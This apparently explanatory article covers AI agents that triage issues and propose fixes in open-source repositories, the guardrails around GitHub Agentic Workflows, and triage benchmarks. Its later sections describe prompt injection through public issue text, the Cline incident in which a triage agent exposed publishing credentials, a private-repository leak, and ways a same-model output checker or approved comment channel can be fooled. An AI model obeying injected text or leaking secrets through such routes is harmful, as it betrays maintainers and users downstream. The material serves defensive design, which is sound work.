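# AI agents that manage software repositories, and why developers limit their control

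## How an open-source repository is run

Repository agents are AI systems that help run a software project by sorting bug reports, writing and reviewing code changes, and doing recurring maintenance. Each one combines a language model (the type of AI program behind chatbots) with tools for reading and acting on a project's files. The people in charge of the project run the agent on their own work. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, these agents work in public, alongside strangers who also contribute.

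An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their history, usually on GitHub, Microsoft's hosting platform. The project also keeps issues and pull requests there. An issue is a public report of a bug, a request or a question. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which takes effect only when someone with permission accepts it, or merges it. Maintainers have the authority to merge changes, close issues and publish releases. A contributor is anyone who submits issues, code or other work, with or without that authority. Most users of a program never become contributors.

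Before users receive a fix for a reported bug, somebody has to sort the report, write the fix, test it, review it, merge it, publish a new version and perhaps copy the fix into older versions. Which of these steps an AI agent can take, and which ones maintainers refuse to give up, depends on what each step involves and who is allowed to take it now.

### Permissions on GitHub

GitHub uses five roles to determine what people can do in a repository. On a public project, anyone with an account can do roughly what the lowest role allows. The table, based on GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, lists the main powers each role adds to those in the row above.

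| Role | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Read | Open issues; send pull requests; comment on and review other people's pull requests |
| Triage | Label, assign, close and reopen any issue or pull request; mark duplicates |
| Write | Change the code; give approvals that count where the project requires them; merge; create releases |
| Maintain | Push changes to protected branches (lines of the code for which the project has set extra conditions); configure how merges work |
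| Admin | Decide who has access; set the protection rules; merge on a protected branch without an approving review; delete the repository |

GitHub added the triage role in 2019. Before that, it offered only read, write and admin roles, so a project that wanted more help with its issues had to give the helper full power to modify the source code, as GitHub explained in *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019). The write role still combines several powers, so anyone who can merge a pull request can also create a release. A project that wants to assign these tasks to different people has to rely on its own rules or on further settings.

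### One bug in CPython

CPython is the reference implementation of the Python programming language, and the program most people use to run Python code. In January 2026 its developers fixed a bug in ctypes, a component that lets Python programs call functions written in C. The bug could crash Python when a programmer used `POINTER(str)` to declare what arguments such a function takes.

The bug is issue 144100 in CPython's tracker, where anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue. According to *Triaging an issue* in the Python Developer's Guide, a usable bug report describes the fault clearly enough for others to reproduce it and includes the platform details and affected versions.

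The next step is triage, which means deciding what an incoming issue or pull request is, whether it is valid and what should happen to it. A triager searches for duplicates, sets labels, alerts the people who know that part of the code and closes reports that are plainly invalid. Anyone can try to reproduce a bug, but labelling and closing require the triage role. GitHub lets a triager close any pull request, but the Python Developer's Guide's *Triage Team* asks triagers to consult a core developer (Python's term for a maintainer) first. The exception is a change with almost no chance of acceptance, for example because it is purely cosmetic or because core developers have already rejected the idea elsewhere.

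Python's triagers also enforce the project's guidelines on AI tools. They have one label for submissions that appear to break the guidelines, which triggers a request that the author explain the work in their own words. A second label closes the submission and is for clear cases, such as low-effort work from people unlikely to respond. Triagers do not apply either label just because someone used an AI tool.

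VanshAgarwal24036 and Stinner (2026), in *gh-144100*, supplied the fix. VanshAgarwal24036 is a contributor's account name, and Victor Stinner is a core developer. Contributors don't need permission to write a fix either. They copy the repository to their own account, change the copy and open a pull request against the original. *Lifecycle of a pull request*, in the Python Developer's Guide, requires the change to include proper tests and stick to one issue or feature. The entire test suite must pass, because a change can interfere with a part of the interpreter that its author never looked at. Unless the change is trivial, the contributor must also sign an agreement letting the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, license the code.

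Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change. CPython's set-up generally blocks a merge while a test is failing. That makes CI the most mechanical step in the sequence, but a person still has to work out why a test failed. The cause may be the new change, an earlier change that was already merged, or a test that sometimes fails for no good reason.

Pull requests can wait a long time for review. Anyone may try out a change and comment on it, but where a project requires approval before merging, only approvals from people with write access count. The Python Developer's Guide advises contributors to be patient because far more people submit pull requests than can review them, and "no one is employed to look at pull requests". A contributor who has heard nothing for a month may post a reminder, and after another week without a reply may ask on the developers'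 forum. Many issues in the tracker already have a fix that cannot be merged because nobody has reviewed it.

New features and upgrades made up the largest share of stalled contributions in *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), followed by fixes for reported issues. These shares may partly reflect how common each type of contribution is. The study's proposed explanation is still plausible: unlike a corrected typo, a new feature often needs a judgement about design, some agreement among developers and an idea of who will maintain it in five years.

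Merging a pull request requires write access, which at CPython comes with membership of the core team. *Accepting pull requests*, in the Python Developer's Guide, lists questions for core developers to settle before they merge. Anyone could check some of these, such as whether the tests pass and whether the contributor has signed the agreement. Others require judgement, such as whether there is a strong enough reason for a change that will break some users' existing programs. A core developer who is unsure about that asks on the forum. After a merge, a core developer can open a second pull request that undoes the first and gives the reason in its message.

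The fix for issue 144100 entered CPython's main branch on 26 January 2026. The main branch becomes the next yearly feature release, so a fix that went only there could take months to reach ordinary users. They get it sooner through a backport, a copy of the fix for an older version that the project still supports. According to CPython's commit log, a program named Miss Islington prepared the copy for Python 3.14 the same day, and the fix went out in version 3.14.3. Stinner backported it to version 3.13 himself on 27 January, but the log of CPython's ctypes code does not record why the program didn't do it. Often a person has to step in because the fix conflicts with the older code. Jelle Zijlstra, another core developer, describes resolving such conflicts by hand when Miss Islington cannot make the copy.

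Fewer people can publish a release than can merge code. Python releases bug-fix versions roughly every two months, and each version has a release manager. According to *Development cycle* in the Python Developer's Guide, only the release manager may change the branch while preparing the final release. Once a version receives only security fixes, only release managers may merge changes into it.

### How people earn authority

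A newcomer to CPython can file issues, propose changes and comment. An active contributor may ask any core developer for the triage role, which requires no set number of issues or months of service. The core developer judges whether the person wants to help, works well with others and has a firm grasp of the tracker, and then mentors the new triager until they can work alone.

Joining the core team is more formal. *How to Become a Core Developer*, a page in the Python Developer's Guide, described the procedure in 2021. An existing member nominates a candidate, the team votes, and the Steering Council, the elected body with overall authority over Python, may object. The new member receives GitHub privileges only after these steps. In this system, people gain authority after others have seen a record of their work.

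In many other projects, a reviewer judges proposed changes in one area of the code and may or may not have the power to merge them. *Governance in Practice* (2026), a study of how projects document their roles, includes marimo, a notebook tool for Python, where core maintainers sort issues and update the CI and are also "the ultimate authority on the direction of the marimo project". Vitess, a database system, holds its maintainers accountable through peer review and votes. Kopia, a backup program, lets trusted contributors commit a change before it is reviewed, whereas CPython's core developers have to submit even their own changes through pull requests. The marimo case is the most relevant to automation because one title covers both daily sorting and the final say over the project's aims, and a project can hand the sorting to a machine without handing over the final say.

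Much of this work is unpaid. *Artificial Intelligence in Open Source Software Engineering*, a literature review by Karim, Lu and Goggins (2026), describes many projects as dependent on volunteer developers and maintainers with little money, and lists burnout among the reasons even mature and widely used projects are abandoned. The Python Software Foundation has some staff, including a developer in residence, but nobody at Python can order a volunteer to review a pull request. Lack of time for this work is the most obvious reason for a project to want automation.

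### Four kinds of automation

Developers use the word "bot" loosely, for programs that differ both in how they work and in who runs them.

Miss Islington is a rule-based bot, meaning that it acts on a repository by fixed rules, without a language model. Before merging a pull request, a core developer adds a label naming the older version that needs the fix. After the merge, the bot comments that it has started, copies the change and opens a new pull request, according to *Cherry picker bot deployed in CPython repo*. If the change conflicts with the older code, a person copies it by hand. If the bot succeeds, a core developer still has to approve the new pull request before the bot merges it, according to the description in Python's *miss-islington*.

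In a forum thread, *Should successful backport PRs by miss-islington be automatically approved?*, one participant suggested dropping the approval requirement. A reply pointed out that people sometimes label changes for backporting when they should not, such as a new feature, which does not belong in a bug-fix release, or a fix for a rare case that risks breaking something else. In both examples, the backport would be a mistake even if the bot copied the code perfectly.

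A coding assistant is an AI tool that one person uses for their own work. In February 2026, CPython's log recorded a fix for a bug that could give one thread of a program a leftover copy of a module after the import had failed in another thread. The fix is credited to Gregory P. Smith, a core developer, and Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. An assistant needs no role in the repository, because the person using it submits the work and is responsible for it.

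A repository agent is a language-model-based system that maintainers run to read and act on their own repository. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026), a study of projects that welcome issues but restrict pull requests, includes Symfony Language Tools as an example. Its maintainers have disabled pull requests, but outsiders can still report problems by opening issues. Once the maintainers understand a problem well enough, they use coding agents to implement a solution.

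An outside agent is an AI agent that sends issues or pull requests to a project but is run by someone other than the maintainers. The CPython forum thread *Using Claude Code to look for issues within CPython?* is close to an example. The person who started it posted a report from eleven specialised agents, built with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that had gone through 1,105 of CPython's C source and header files. The poster suggested that the findings might also give first-time contributors somewhere to start. Maintainers could ignore the report because it was posted on a forum. If the poster had filed the findings one by one as issues or pull requests, they would have joined the queue that triagers and reviewers already struggle to clear.

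An outside agent and a repository agent may use the same language model and write equally good code, but they differ in who chose the task and who has to check the result. A maintainer can therefore reject the work of outside agents and still run their own agent without being inconsistent. Symfony Language Tools, for example, accepts no pull requests from the public, while its maintainers write code with agents.

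## How a repository agent is built and what it may do

A language model by itself only produces text. To label an issue or open a pull request, it needs a program that supplies it with information, carries out the actions described in its text, and ends the run. Maintainers control a repository agent mainly through this program, because they can change what the program permits without changing the model.

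On GitHub, the program can run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs when something happens in a repository. Many projects already use Actions for CI. Maintainers define each job in a workflow, a settings file stored with the code. In 2026 GitHub added GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets maintainers assign a workflow's task to a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code.

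### From trigger to record

According to GitHub, the workflow that runs an agent can start when someone opens an issue or pull request, on a schedule, when someone types a command in a comment, or when a maintainer launches it by hand. A failed CI run can also start the workflow, so that the agent looks for the cause. Before the agent starts, the workflow checks that the person who triggered it has a sufficient role and that any end date the maintainers set has not passed.

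Next, the workflow gives the model the maintainers' instructions, the text of the issue or pull request, and usually a copy of the code. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says the software cleans any text from users before the model sees it. It disables mentions that would notify people, blanks out links to unapproved sites, strips invisible control characters and cuts anything over half a megabyte. This cleaning does not change misleading sentences written in ordinary English.

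The model then calls tools by replying with a request, such as a search of existing issues for an error message. The program around it runs the search and returns the result. The model reads the result and either makes another request or finishes. For a report like CPython's ctypes crash, an agent might search for duplicates, open the file that handles pointer types and look at recent changes to it before choosing a label. Unlike a rule-based bot, an agent may take different steps if it runs twice on the same issue. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives this unpredictability as one reason agents need safeguards that ordinary automation doesn't need.

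When the agent has finished looking, it proposes an action, such as a label, a comment or a pull request. In a simple set-up, the agent could carry out the action itself with a tool that writes directly to the repository. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent instead puts its request in a file and stops. A separate job with write permission carries out the request if it passes the checks.

Some of those checks are fixed rules. For instance, a maintainer can limit the agent to three pull requests per run. Another check uses a second AI agent to search the proposed changes for leaked passwords, malicious code and signs that somebody has manipulated the first agent, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains. The second agent has no permission to write to the repository, but if it fails the proposed changes, the run ends before any of them are made. By default it uses the same AI engine as the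 first agent, so wording that fooled the first might also fool the second. A fixed limit on pull requests is cruder, but no wording can get around it. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each run before any writing job starts, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.

Finally, the run leaves a record that includes the prompt the model received, the tools it called, the network addresses it contacted, the changes it proposed and what the run cost. Without this record, a maintainer who found a strange comment on an issue could not trace the text that led to it. GitHub's competitor GitLab keeps a similar record. DQ Channels' *GitLab agentic automations* describes scheduled agents, still in beta in GitLab 19.6, that each run under a dedicated account with limited permissions. GitLab's audit log distinguishes their actions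 from people's.

### A plain-language file and its compiled copy

GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, developed Agentic Workflows with Microsoft Research and a team from Microsoft's cloud business. GitHub opened a technical preview on 13 February 2026 and announced the public preview on 11 June. The software has been generally available since 28 October 2026, on both free and paid plans. Rojas notes that GitHub has not disclosed how many projects use it. The code is open source. Maintainers can choose which coding agent does the work, and the options include GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini.

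To create a workflow, a maintainer writes a file in Markdown, a simple format for plain text. The top of the file holds settings, such as what triggers the agent and what it may do. Below the settings, the maintainer describes the task in ordinary English. A command-line tool then compiles, or translates, the file into a second, much more detailed one. GitHub runs this second file, which is an ordinary Actions workflow.

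In strict mode, the compiler rejects a file that gives the agent permission to write or opens the network to a whole range of addresses. It also locks each outside component the workflow uses to an exact version, so that the component's owner cannot later swap in different code without the project noticing.

Both files go into the repository, so a change to the agent's powers can go through the same review as a change to the software. For this reason, GitHub's launch post advises maintainers to treat the Markdown file as code. GitHub also expects most people to have an AI assistant write the file. When they do, the settings at the top deserve the closest reading. Anyone who can merge a change to those settings can widen what the agent may do.

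By default, the agent can read the repository but cannot change it. Any change has to go through what GitHub calls safe outputs, a list of actions that the maintainers approved in advance. Examples in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* include creating issues, posting comments, opening pull requests and adding labels. If the agent requests an action that is not on the list, the request has no effect.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* explains why the company chose to limit agents to a pre-approved list of actions. If agents couldn't write to the repository at all, they could only give advice. Asking a person to approve every action would create a bottleneck and defeat the purpose of automation. Broad permissions would avoid both problems, but at a risk GitHub considers unacceptable. With a pre-approved list, maintainers decide once for a whole class of actions. This works well when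 the actions are similar and easy to undo, which is much more true of adding labels than of accepting new features.

A project can instead run a coding agent directly inside an ordinary workflow. The agent then works in the same environment as the workflow's other steps and has the same permissions as the workflow. If its task is to label issues, it needs permission to write to issues for the whole run, including while it reads text from strangers. GitHub argues that this approach often gives agents more permission than the task requires. GitHub has a product to promote, but its argument doesn't depend on that product. A careful maintainer could build a set-up with narrow permissions by hand, but would have to get every part right without a compiler to reject mistakes.

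Some developers object to repository agents altogether. InfoQ's *GitHub Agentic Workflows Unleash AI-Driven Repository Automation* collected Hacker News comments on the technical preview. One commenter saw value in using a language model to help write a CI workflow, but not in having one take part in CI continuously. Another did not want a workflow that "spams my repo" with AI-written rewrites and documentation changes. Both were objecting to agents that maintainers would run themselves.

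GitHub partly agrees with the first commenter. It tells maintainers to keep their existing workflows for building, testing and releasing software, where the same input should always give the same result, and to use agents for repetitive work that requires some interpretation. It suggests starting with comments, drafts and reports before letting an agent open pull requests. According to the launch post, Agentic Workflows never merges pull requests automatically, and a person must always review and approve them.

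### The issue-triage workflow line by line

GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* includes the full text of an agent that triages new issues, which the team presents as the simplest useful example. The agent's settings take up only a few lines.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `timeout-minutes: 5` | Stops the run after five minutes |
| `on: issue`, with the types `opened` and `reopened` | Starts a run whenever somebody opens or reopens an issue |
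| `permissions: issues: read` | Lets the agent read issues without changing them |
| `tools: github`, with the toolsets `issues` and `labels` | Gives the agent GitHub's tools for looking up issues and labels |
| `safe-outputs: add-labels`, with a list of allowed labels | Lets the agent request labels from that list and no others |
| `safe-outputs: add-comment` | Lets the agent request a comment, under the default conditions |

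The trigger affects the project's costs as well as its workload, because each run uses a paid language model. Rojas reports a default cap of $10 per run. On a public project, anyone with an account can start a run by opening an issue, so the cap limits the cost of each run but not the total bill.

The list of allowed labels contains `bug`, `feature`, `enhancement`, `documentation`, `question`, `help-wanted` and `good-first-issue`. Most describe what kind of report the issue is. If the agent confuses a feature with an enhancement, a triager can correct the label in seconds.

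The labels `help-wanted` and `good-first-issue` matter more because volunteers use them to find work. Maintainers use the first to show that they would welcome a fix, and the second to show that a beginner could manage it. If an agent applies either label by mistake, a newcomer could waste a weekend on a problem that is far too hard, or on a change the maintainers don't want. A cautious project could remove both from the list of labels the agent may apply and let a person apply them.

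The list has no label for duplicate or invalid reports, and the workflow does not let the agent close anything. The agent therefore has less power than a person with GitHub's triage role. GitHub's permissions alone could not limit the agent this way, because the job that adds the labels needs permission to write to issues, which would also allow it to close them. Only the safe-outputs software restricts the job to adding labels from the list.

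The instructions follow the settings and consist of two short paragraphs and a list. They tell the agent to find open issues that have no labels, read the title and description of each, and add one label from the list. It should skip any issue that already has one of these labels or is assigned to someone. After examining the issue in the context of the code, it should post a comment that mentions the author, explains the label and briefly outlines how the project might address the issue.

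The software enforces the settings, but it relies on the model to follow the instructions. If the agent tries to add a label called `security`, the request fails because the label isn't on the list. But no setting in the file prevents the agent from labeling an issue that a developer is already working on, because the rule about assigned issues appears only in the English instructions. A maintainer who needs a rule to hold every time should use a setting for it if one exists.

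Although one new issue starts the run, the agent's instructions cover every open issue without a label. On an old project, it might work through a backlog of old issues until its five minutes run out.

The agent has the most freedom in the comment. It can only choose labels from a list of seven words, but in a comment it can give wrong advice or describe a planned fix that nobody has agreed to. Someone who requests a feature and gets a friendly outline of how the project could build it may reasonably think the maintainers have accepted the idea. GitHub Next kept the example simple on purpose and expects projects to adapt it, and the wording of the comment would be a sensible place to start.

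### Why builders separate the parts

GitHub's engineers assumed from the start that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. The steps of an ordinary GitHub Actions job share one machine and can see each other's files and credentials. This is convenient when a person has written every step in advance and knows what each will do, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, partly from text it finds. If somebody manipulated an agent in that shared environment, they could reach everything else in it.

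The agent that reads the issue, the second agent that checks its output and the job that writes to the repository therefore run in isolation from one another. A failure in one can affect the others only through the file it passes on. GitHub Next also divides the work by task, and its collection of examples contains more than fifty specialised workflows. An agent that sorts reports from strangers does not need to edit code, and one that updates documentation can often work without reading new issues. Dividing the work this way creates more settings files that somebody has to keep correct.

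A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and programs the agent can reach. It keeps the agent from tampering with the other parts of the workflow or reading their credentials. Coding agents are hard to confine because they need compilers and many other programs. GitHub compromised by letting the agent read most of the machine's files but not change them, and by hiding selected folders completely. The version released in October can also run the agent in a small virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer.

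Network limits are meant to stop an agent from sending confidential information it has read to an attacker's website. GitHub's firewall routes the agent's traffic through a filter that only lets it contact approved addresses. The firewall cannot stop the agent from putting confidential text in a GitHub comment, because the comment leaves by an approved route. The checks on the agent's output have to catch that.

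GitHub keeps secrets, the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to other services, away from the agent, so a manipulated agent cannot leak them. Each job gets only the access its task requires. The job that adds labels can write to issues but not to code, while the job that opens pull requests can save the proposed code and open the request. Even the key for the language model is kept in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests. Code running alongside the agent can still send requests through that program, so it might waste the project's money, but it cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

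InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that these protections do not cover workflows that receive direct write permission, or custom jobs that maintainers add. Two projects that use GitHub Agentic Workflows can therefore face very different risks, and anyone who wants to know what a particular agent can do has to read its settings.

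### Text written by strangers

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. When maintainers ask an agent to label an issue, the model reads their request along with whatever a stranger wrote in the issue, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. The attacker doesn't need a role in the repository, because they are trying to steer how the agent uses the permissions it already has.

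Public repositories are unusually exposed because anyone can file an issue. In a company's private repository, the people who can write to the agent are mostly colleagues. An agent may work safely on internal code for a year without anyone hostile ever reading its settings, so open-source maintainers have reason to be careful about reports of success from businesses, including those in GitHub's own announcements.

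GitHub's main safeguard is to control what the agent sees. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, describes a filter, used alongside safe outputs, that removes text from untrusted authors before the agent can read it. On public repositories, the filter by default admits only content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. Maintainers can make it stricter, so the agent sees only material the project has already merged, or relax it in steps until it admits everything. They can also block particular users, or let a trusted reviewer approve a single issue for the agent to read.

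GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar barrier for pull requests, a default that stops those from forks (the copies in which outside contributors work) from triggering an agent. A project that wants an agent to look at outside contributions has to allow pull requests from all forks or from forks it names.

Issue triage, the example GitHub Next offers to beginners, doesn't fit these defaults. It is meant to handle reports from people the project doesn't know, and the default filter would hide those reports. GitHub Next describes triage on public repositories as one of the rare cases where maintainers might turn the protection off.

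With the filter off, safety depends on limiting what the agent can do. If an attacker took complete control of the published triage agent and the other barriers held, they could make it add the wrong labels and post an unwanted comment, a nuisance that a person could clean up. The danger grows quickly when the agent can also see private information or run commands in an environment that matters to the project.

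In July 2026 the security company Noma Security disclosed that a public issue could cause a GitHub Agentic Workflow to reveal data from a private repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported this as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) described the workflow as misconfigured, which puts more of the responsibility on whoever set it up. Both descriptions can be fair, since a maintainer may have granted too much access, and a product that many non-specialists use should make that mistake hard to make. Either way, an agent that can read only the public repository it works on has no private code to reveal.

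### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install on their own computers. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Cline's team traced the release to an agent it had set up to sort the project's issues.

According to Cline's account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the project added a workflow in December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude analysed each new issue. Any GitHub user could write the issue text, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. That machine was not fully separate from the process Cline used to prepare its releases. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to reach the credentials for publishing Cline, even though the agent did not need them for its task.

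The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. This restriction helped, and Cline later found no unauthorised changes in its source code. It was not enough, however, because the permissions did not cover what the agent could reach by running commands. Rizwan compares the arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands on the project's machine.

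Cline had several chances to prevent the release. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January, but Cline did not deal with his report until he made the problem public on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. Eight days later, somebody used that credential to publish version 2.3.0.

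The consequences were mild. The altered version installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program, on the user's computer without permission. Cline compared the release with the previous one and found that its own program was unchanged. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory in a public database of vulnerabilities, rates the severity as low and confirms that the release was available for about eight hours. The advisory mentions only a compromised credential, so the link to the triage agent rests on the post-mortem, though Cline had little to gain from inventing an explanation that embarrassed it.

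Version 2.3.0 was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it, according to Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity. That count may include automated systems and repeat installations, so fewer people may have been affected. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release within about 15 minutes, but the corrected version did not appear until late that morning in California. Whoever published 2.3.0 could have included harmful code, which thousands of installations would have received before the correction.

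Cline fixed its publishing process as well as the agent. It replaced its long-lived npm credentials with a method that ties each release to a specific run of its release workflow. When the project cancels a credential, somebody now tests whether it has stopped working. At the time of the post-mortem, Cline was still setting up a formal process for answering security reports. Such a process might have prevented the episode.

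Cline removed its AI triage workflows. Rizwan writes that any replacement will be read-only and unable to run commands. This is stricter than GitHub Next's example, in which the agent can still have labels and comments posted on its behalf. Under Cline's new rule, an agent could summarise a report for a maintainer, but the maintainer would have to apply the label.

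## Issues: sorting, reproducing and closing reports

The agent in GitHub Next's example only labels issues and comments on them, which is a small part of triage. Developers have also tried to automate the rest of triage, as well as reproducing and diagnosing bugs, and automation tends to fail differently at each task.

| Task | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The report and the project's list of labels | One or more labels | A label that is true but too vague to help anyone |
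| Duplicate detection | The new report and the older ones most like it | The matching report, or none | Treating two bugs with the same symptom as one |
| Priority | The report and the project's idea of what is urgent | A level such as low, medium or high | Calling every unclear case medium |
| Assignment | The report and a record of who has handled similar ones | A developer's name | Choosing someone who no longer works on that code |
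| Reproduction | The reporter's steps and a copy of the software | A test or small program that triggers the failure | A program that fails for some other reason |
| Diagnosis | The reproduced failure and the code | The cause | A convincing account of the wrong cause |
| Closing | The report and whatever people have learned since | A closed issue, ideally with a reason | Closing a report of a bug that still exists |

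An agent can classify, compare, rank and assign reports just by reading them. To reproduce a bug, it has to run software, often including example code from the stranger who reported it. Reproduction is therefore riskier to automate than labelling, as Cline's experience with an agent that could run commands showed.

### How accurately models sort reports

TianoCore develops open-source firmware, the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) used 75 bugs from TianoCore's main project, EDK II, to test how well ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could spot invalid reports, find duplicates, set priorities and assign developers.

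The models' accuracy looks high for most of these tasks, partly because the sample contained so few difficult cases. For example, only four of the 75 reports were invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model at finding them, caught one of the four on average. Its accuracy was still 94.7%, the same as if it had called every report valid.

To find duplicates, the system retrieves the five reports most similar in wording and meaning, then asks the model whether any of them has the same root cause in the same part of the code. The sample contained two known pairs of duplicates, and the most accurate models found one pair with no false alarms. However, the researchers had discovered both pairs by checking reports that the models flagged, so any duplicate that every model missed was not counted.

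Priority depends more on a project's own habits. Siavash and colleagues wrote EDK II's habits into the prompt, so that a failure preventing everyone from building the software counted as high priority, and one affecting a single compiler as medium. The best model agreed with the developers on 67.1% of the bugs, compared with about 43% for a program that always answered "medium". Adding examples from the project's previous bug tracker lowered accuracy for nine of the ten models. The researchers attribute this to the old tracker's different conventions. Old reports can therefore mislead an agent if nobody checks whether the project still follows the same conventions.

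Assignment produced the best result. GPT-5.5 named the right developer for 36 of the 37 bugs whose first assignee the researchers knew. But it had a lot of help from the prompt, which included hints about which developer usually handled which kind of problem and the correct answers for the other 36 bugs. Some of those bugs were newer than the one being assigned, so an agent in real use would not have had their answers.

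Siavash and colleagues also claim a 99.95% reduction in triage time, from almost 11 days to about seven minutes. This compares the average time a bug waited for its first assignee with the time the script took to process all 37 bugs. For much of the 11 days, probably nobody was looking at the bug. The script also only suggests an assignee, and in a volunteer project that person still has to agree to do the work.

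Classification is hard to score because two sensible people may label the same report differently. Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LabelMate*, which used 16,500 issue reports from 30 popular GitHub projects. They first had three small open models invent labels for 13,210 of the reports. The models produced 14,960 different labels, including both "ui" and "user interface". Most labels appeared on only one report, so they couldn't help anyone find related issues.

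The researchers' system, LabelMate, uses a fixed list of labels instead. To make the list, the researchers discarded labels that only one model had used on only one report. They grouped the rest by meaning and kept the most common label from each group. After they removed the names of particular tools and other labels that described too little, 275 remained. When a new report arrives, the system finds the three most similar old reports, and the model chooses only from those reports' labels.

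A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, rated 89.84% of LabelMate's labels as accurate, compared with 86.77% of the developers' own labels. LabelMate had an advantage in this comparison because it chose from old reports whose labels DeepSeek-R1 had already approved. One of the researchers checked 80 of DeepSeek-R1's earlier decisions and agreed with 72.

Models did much worse when Johnston and colleagues compared the models' labels with the ones developers had applied. The test used each project's own list of labels, and the best F1 score was 0.60. A score of 1 would mean the model applied exactly the same labels as the developers.

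Some of the disagreement comes from shortcomings in the developers' labels. One researcher reread 67 reports and found that for 24 of them, at least one version of the system described the problem in more technical detail than the developers did. For example, the developers of Spring Boot, a Java framework, labelled a request to run Docker tests in parallel simply as a "task". The models labelled it an enhancement involving containers, which describes the request better. But the developers may use "task" to plan their own work. If so, an agent that replaced the label would make the tracker less useful to the team.

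The tests also left out labels such as `wontfix` and `help-wanted`, because these labels depend on what happens to an issue after it arrives. They often record maintainers' decisions, so an agent's accuracy at describing reports is little evidence that it should apply them.

A project can reasonably let an agent apply purely descriptive labels unsupervised, because mistakes are easy to correct. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes an agent that does this in the repository for GitHub's own Agentic Workflows software. Several times a day, it labels any unlabelled issues and states its reasons and confidence. The stated confidence is only useful if the agent is right more often when that confidence is high, and Siavash and colleagues plan to study this next.

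### From report to tested fix at Astro

The maintainers of Astro, an open-source framework for building websites, run agents that take a bug report through to a proposed fix. Phillips writes in *How we built a software factory* that they started with triage because reproducing a single issue could take hours and was among the least rewarding parts of the job. They wrote instructions for an agent, tested them on their own computers and then moved them into GitHub Actions.

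The agents follow the steps a maintainer would take:

1. **Reproduce.** Copy the example project that the reporter supplied and check whether the bug appears.
2. **Diagnose.** Add logging to the code to find out where things go wrong.
3. **Verify.** Read the tests, code comments and documentation to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or intentional.
4. **Fix.** Turn the reproduction into failing tests, then write a fix that suits the project's architecture.

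A separate agent handles each step because, as Phillips explains, language models tend to force a solution even when there may be no bug. The agents work in isolation and pass on their findings in a file called `report.md`, so the agent that decides whether the behaviour is intentional doesn't also write the fix. Mistakes can still get through, for example if the first agent wrongly reports that it has reproduced the bug and the others rely on its report.

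The pipeline tracks each issue only through its labels and comments, so users can follow its progress on the issue page. A new issue gets a label meaning that it needs triage, and a later label shows that a user has confirmed a fix. The pipeline reads the label and the comments to decide what to do next. But the comments may come from anyone, so attackers can also use them for prompt injection. The published set-up uses separate keys for reading and writing, an extra precaution of the kind GitHub recommends.

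Once the agents have a possible fix, the pipeline publishes a preview release, a temporary version of Astro that includes the change, and posts the findings, logs and installation instructions on the issue. The reporter tries the preview on their own project, and the pipeline opens a pull request only if they confirm that it works. In an example from InfoQ (2026), a July 2026 issue with Astro's Container API received the label for a verified fix after the reporter confirmed the bot's solution.

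Asking the reporter to test an agent's fix is a good check because their project is the only place where the bug is known to occur. An agent can write a test that passes and still miss the reporter's problem. But the reporter can only confirm that their own problem is gone, and may not notice if the change has broken something else. They also have to come back to the issue and install AI-written code before normal pull request review begins.

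Astro had this problem with a group of bugs in hot module replacement, which updates a web page during development without reloading it. The agent kept changing the same condition in the code. Each change fixed the reported bug but caused others that the project had no tests to catch. The maintainers added a comment explaining why the condition was there, and the agent stopped making that mistake.

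The comment worked because it put a maintainer's knowledge where the agent would find it on its next run, and it would also help a human newcomer. A test would give stronger protection, since it would fail even if a model ignored the comment. Phillips concludes more broadly that when an agent cannot find the right solution, the code is probably unclear, poorly documented or short of tests. This idea can help maintainers find weak spots in a project, but it is generous to agents because it blames every failure on the code.

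Phillips reports that the number of open issues fell from over 200 to about 30 and predicts that it will reach zero within about a month, for the first time in the project's history of more than five years. It is unclear whether Astro reached zero. The figures come from the builders themselves, in a post that also promotes Flue, the agent framework that grew out of the project. Phillips says the team did not automatically close old issues or ignore reports, but does not specify how many issues were fixed and how many were duplicates or intended behaviour.

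The maintainers had worried that automated replies would distance them from their users. Phillips believes the opposite happened and that the maintainers now spend more time discussing new features and helping contributors. If so, the agents have taken over work the maintainers disliked and left them more time to decide Astro's direction.

### How often maintainers use AI on bug reports

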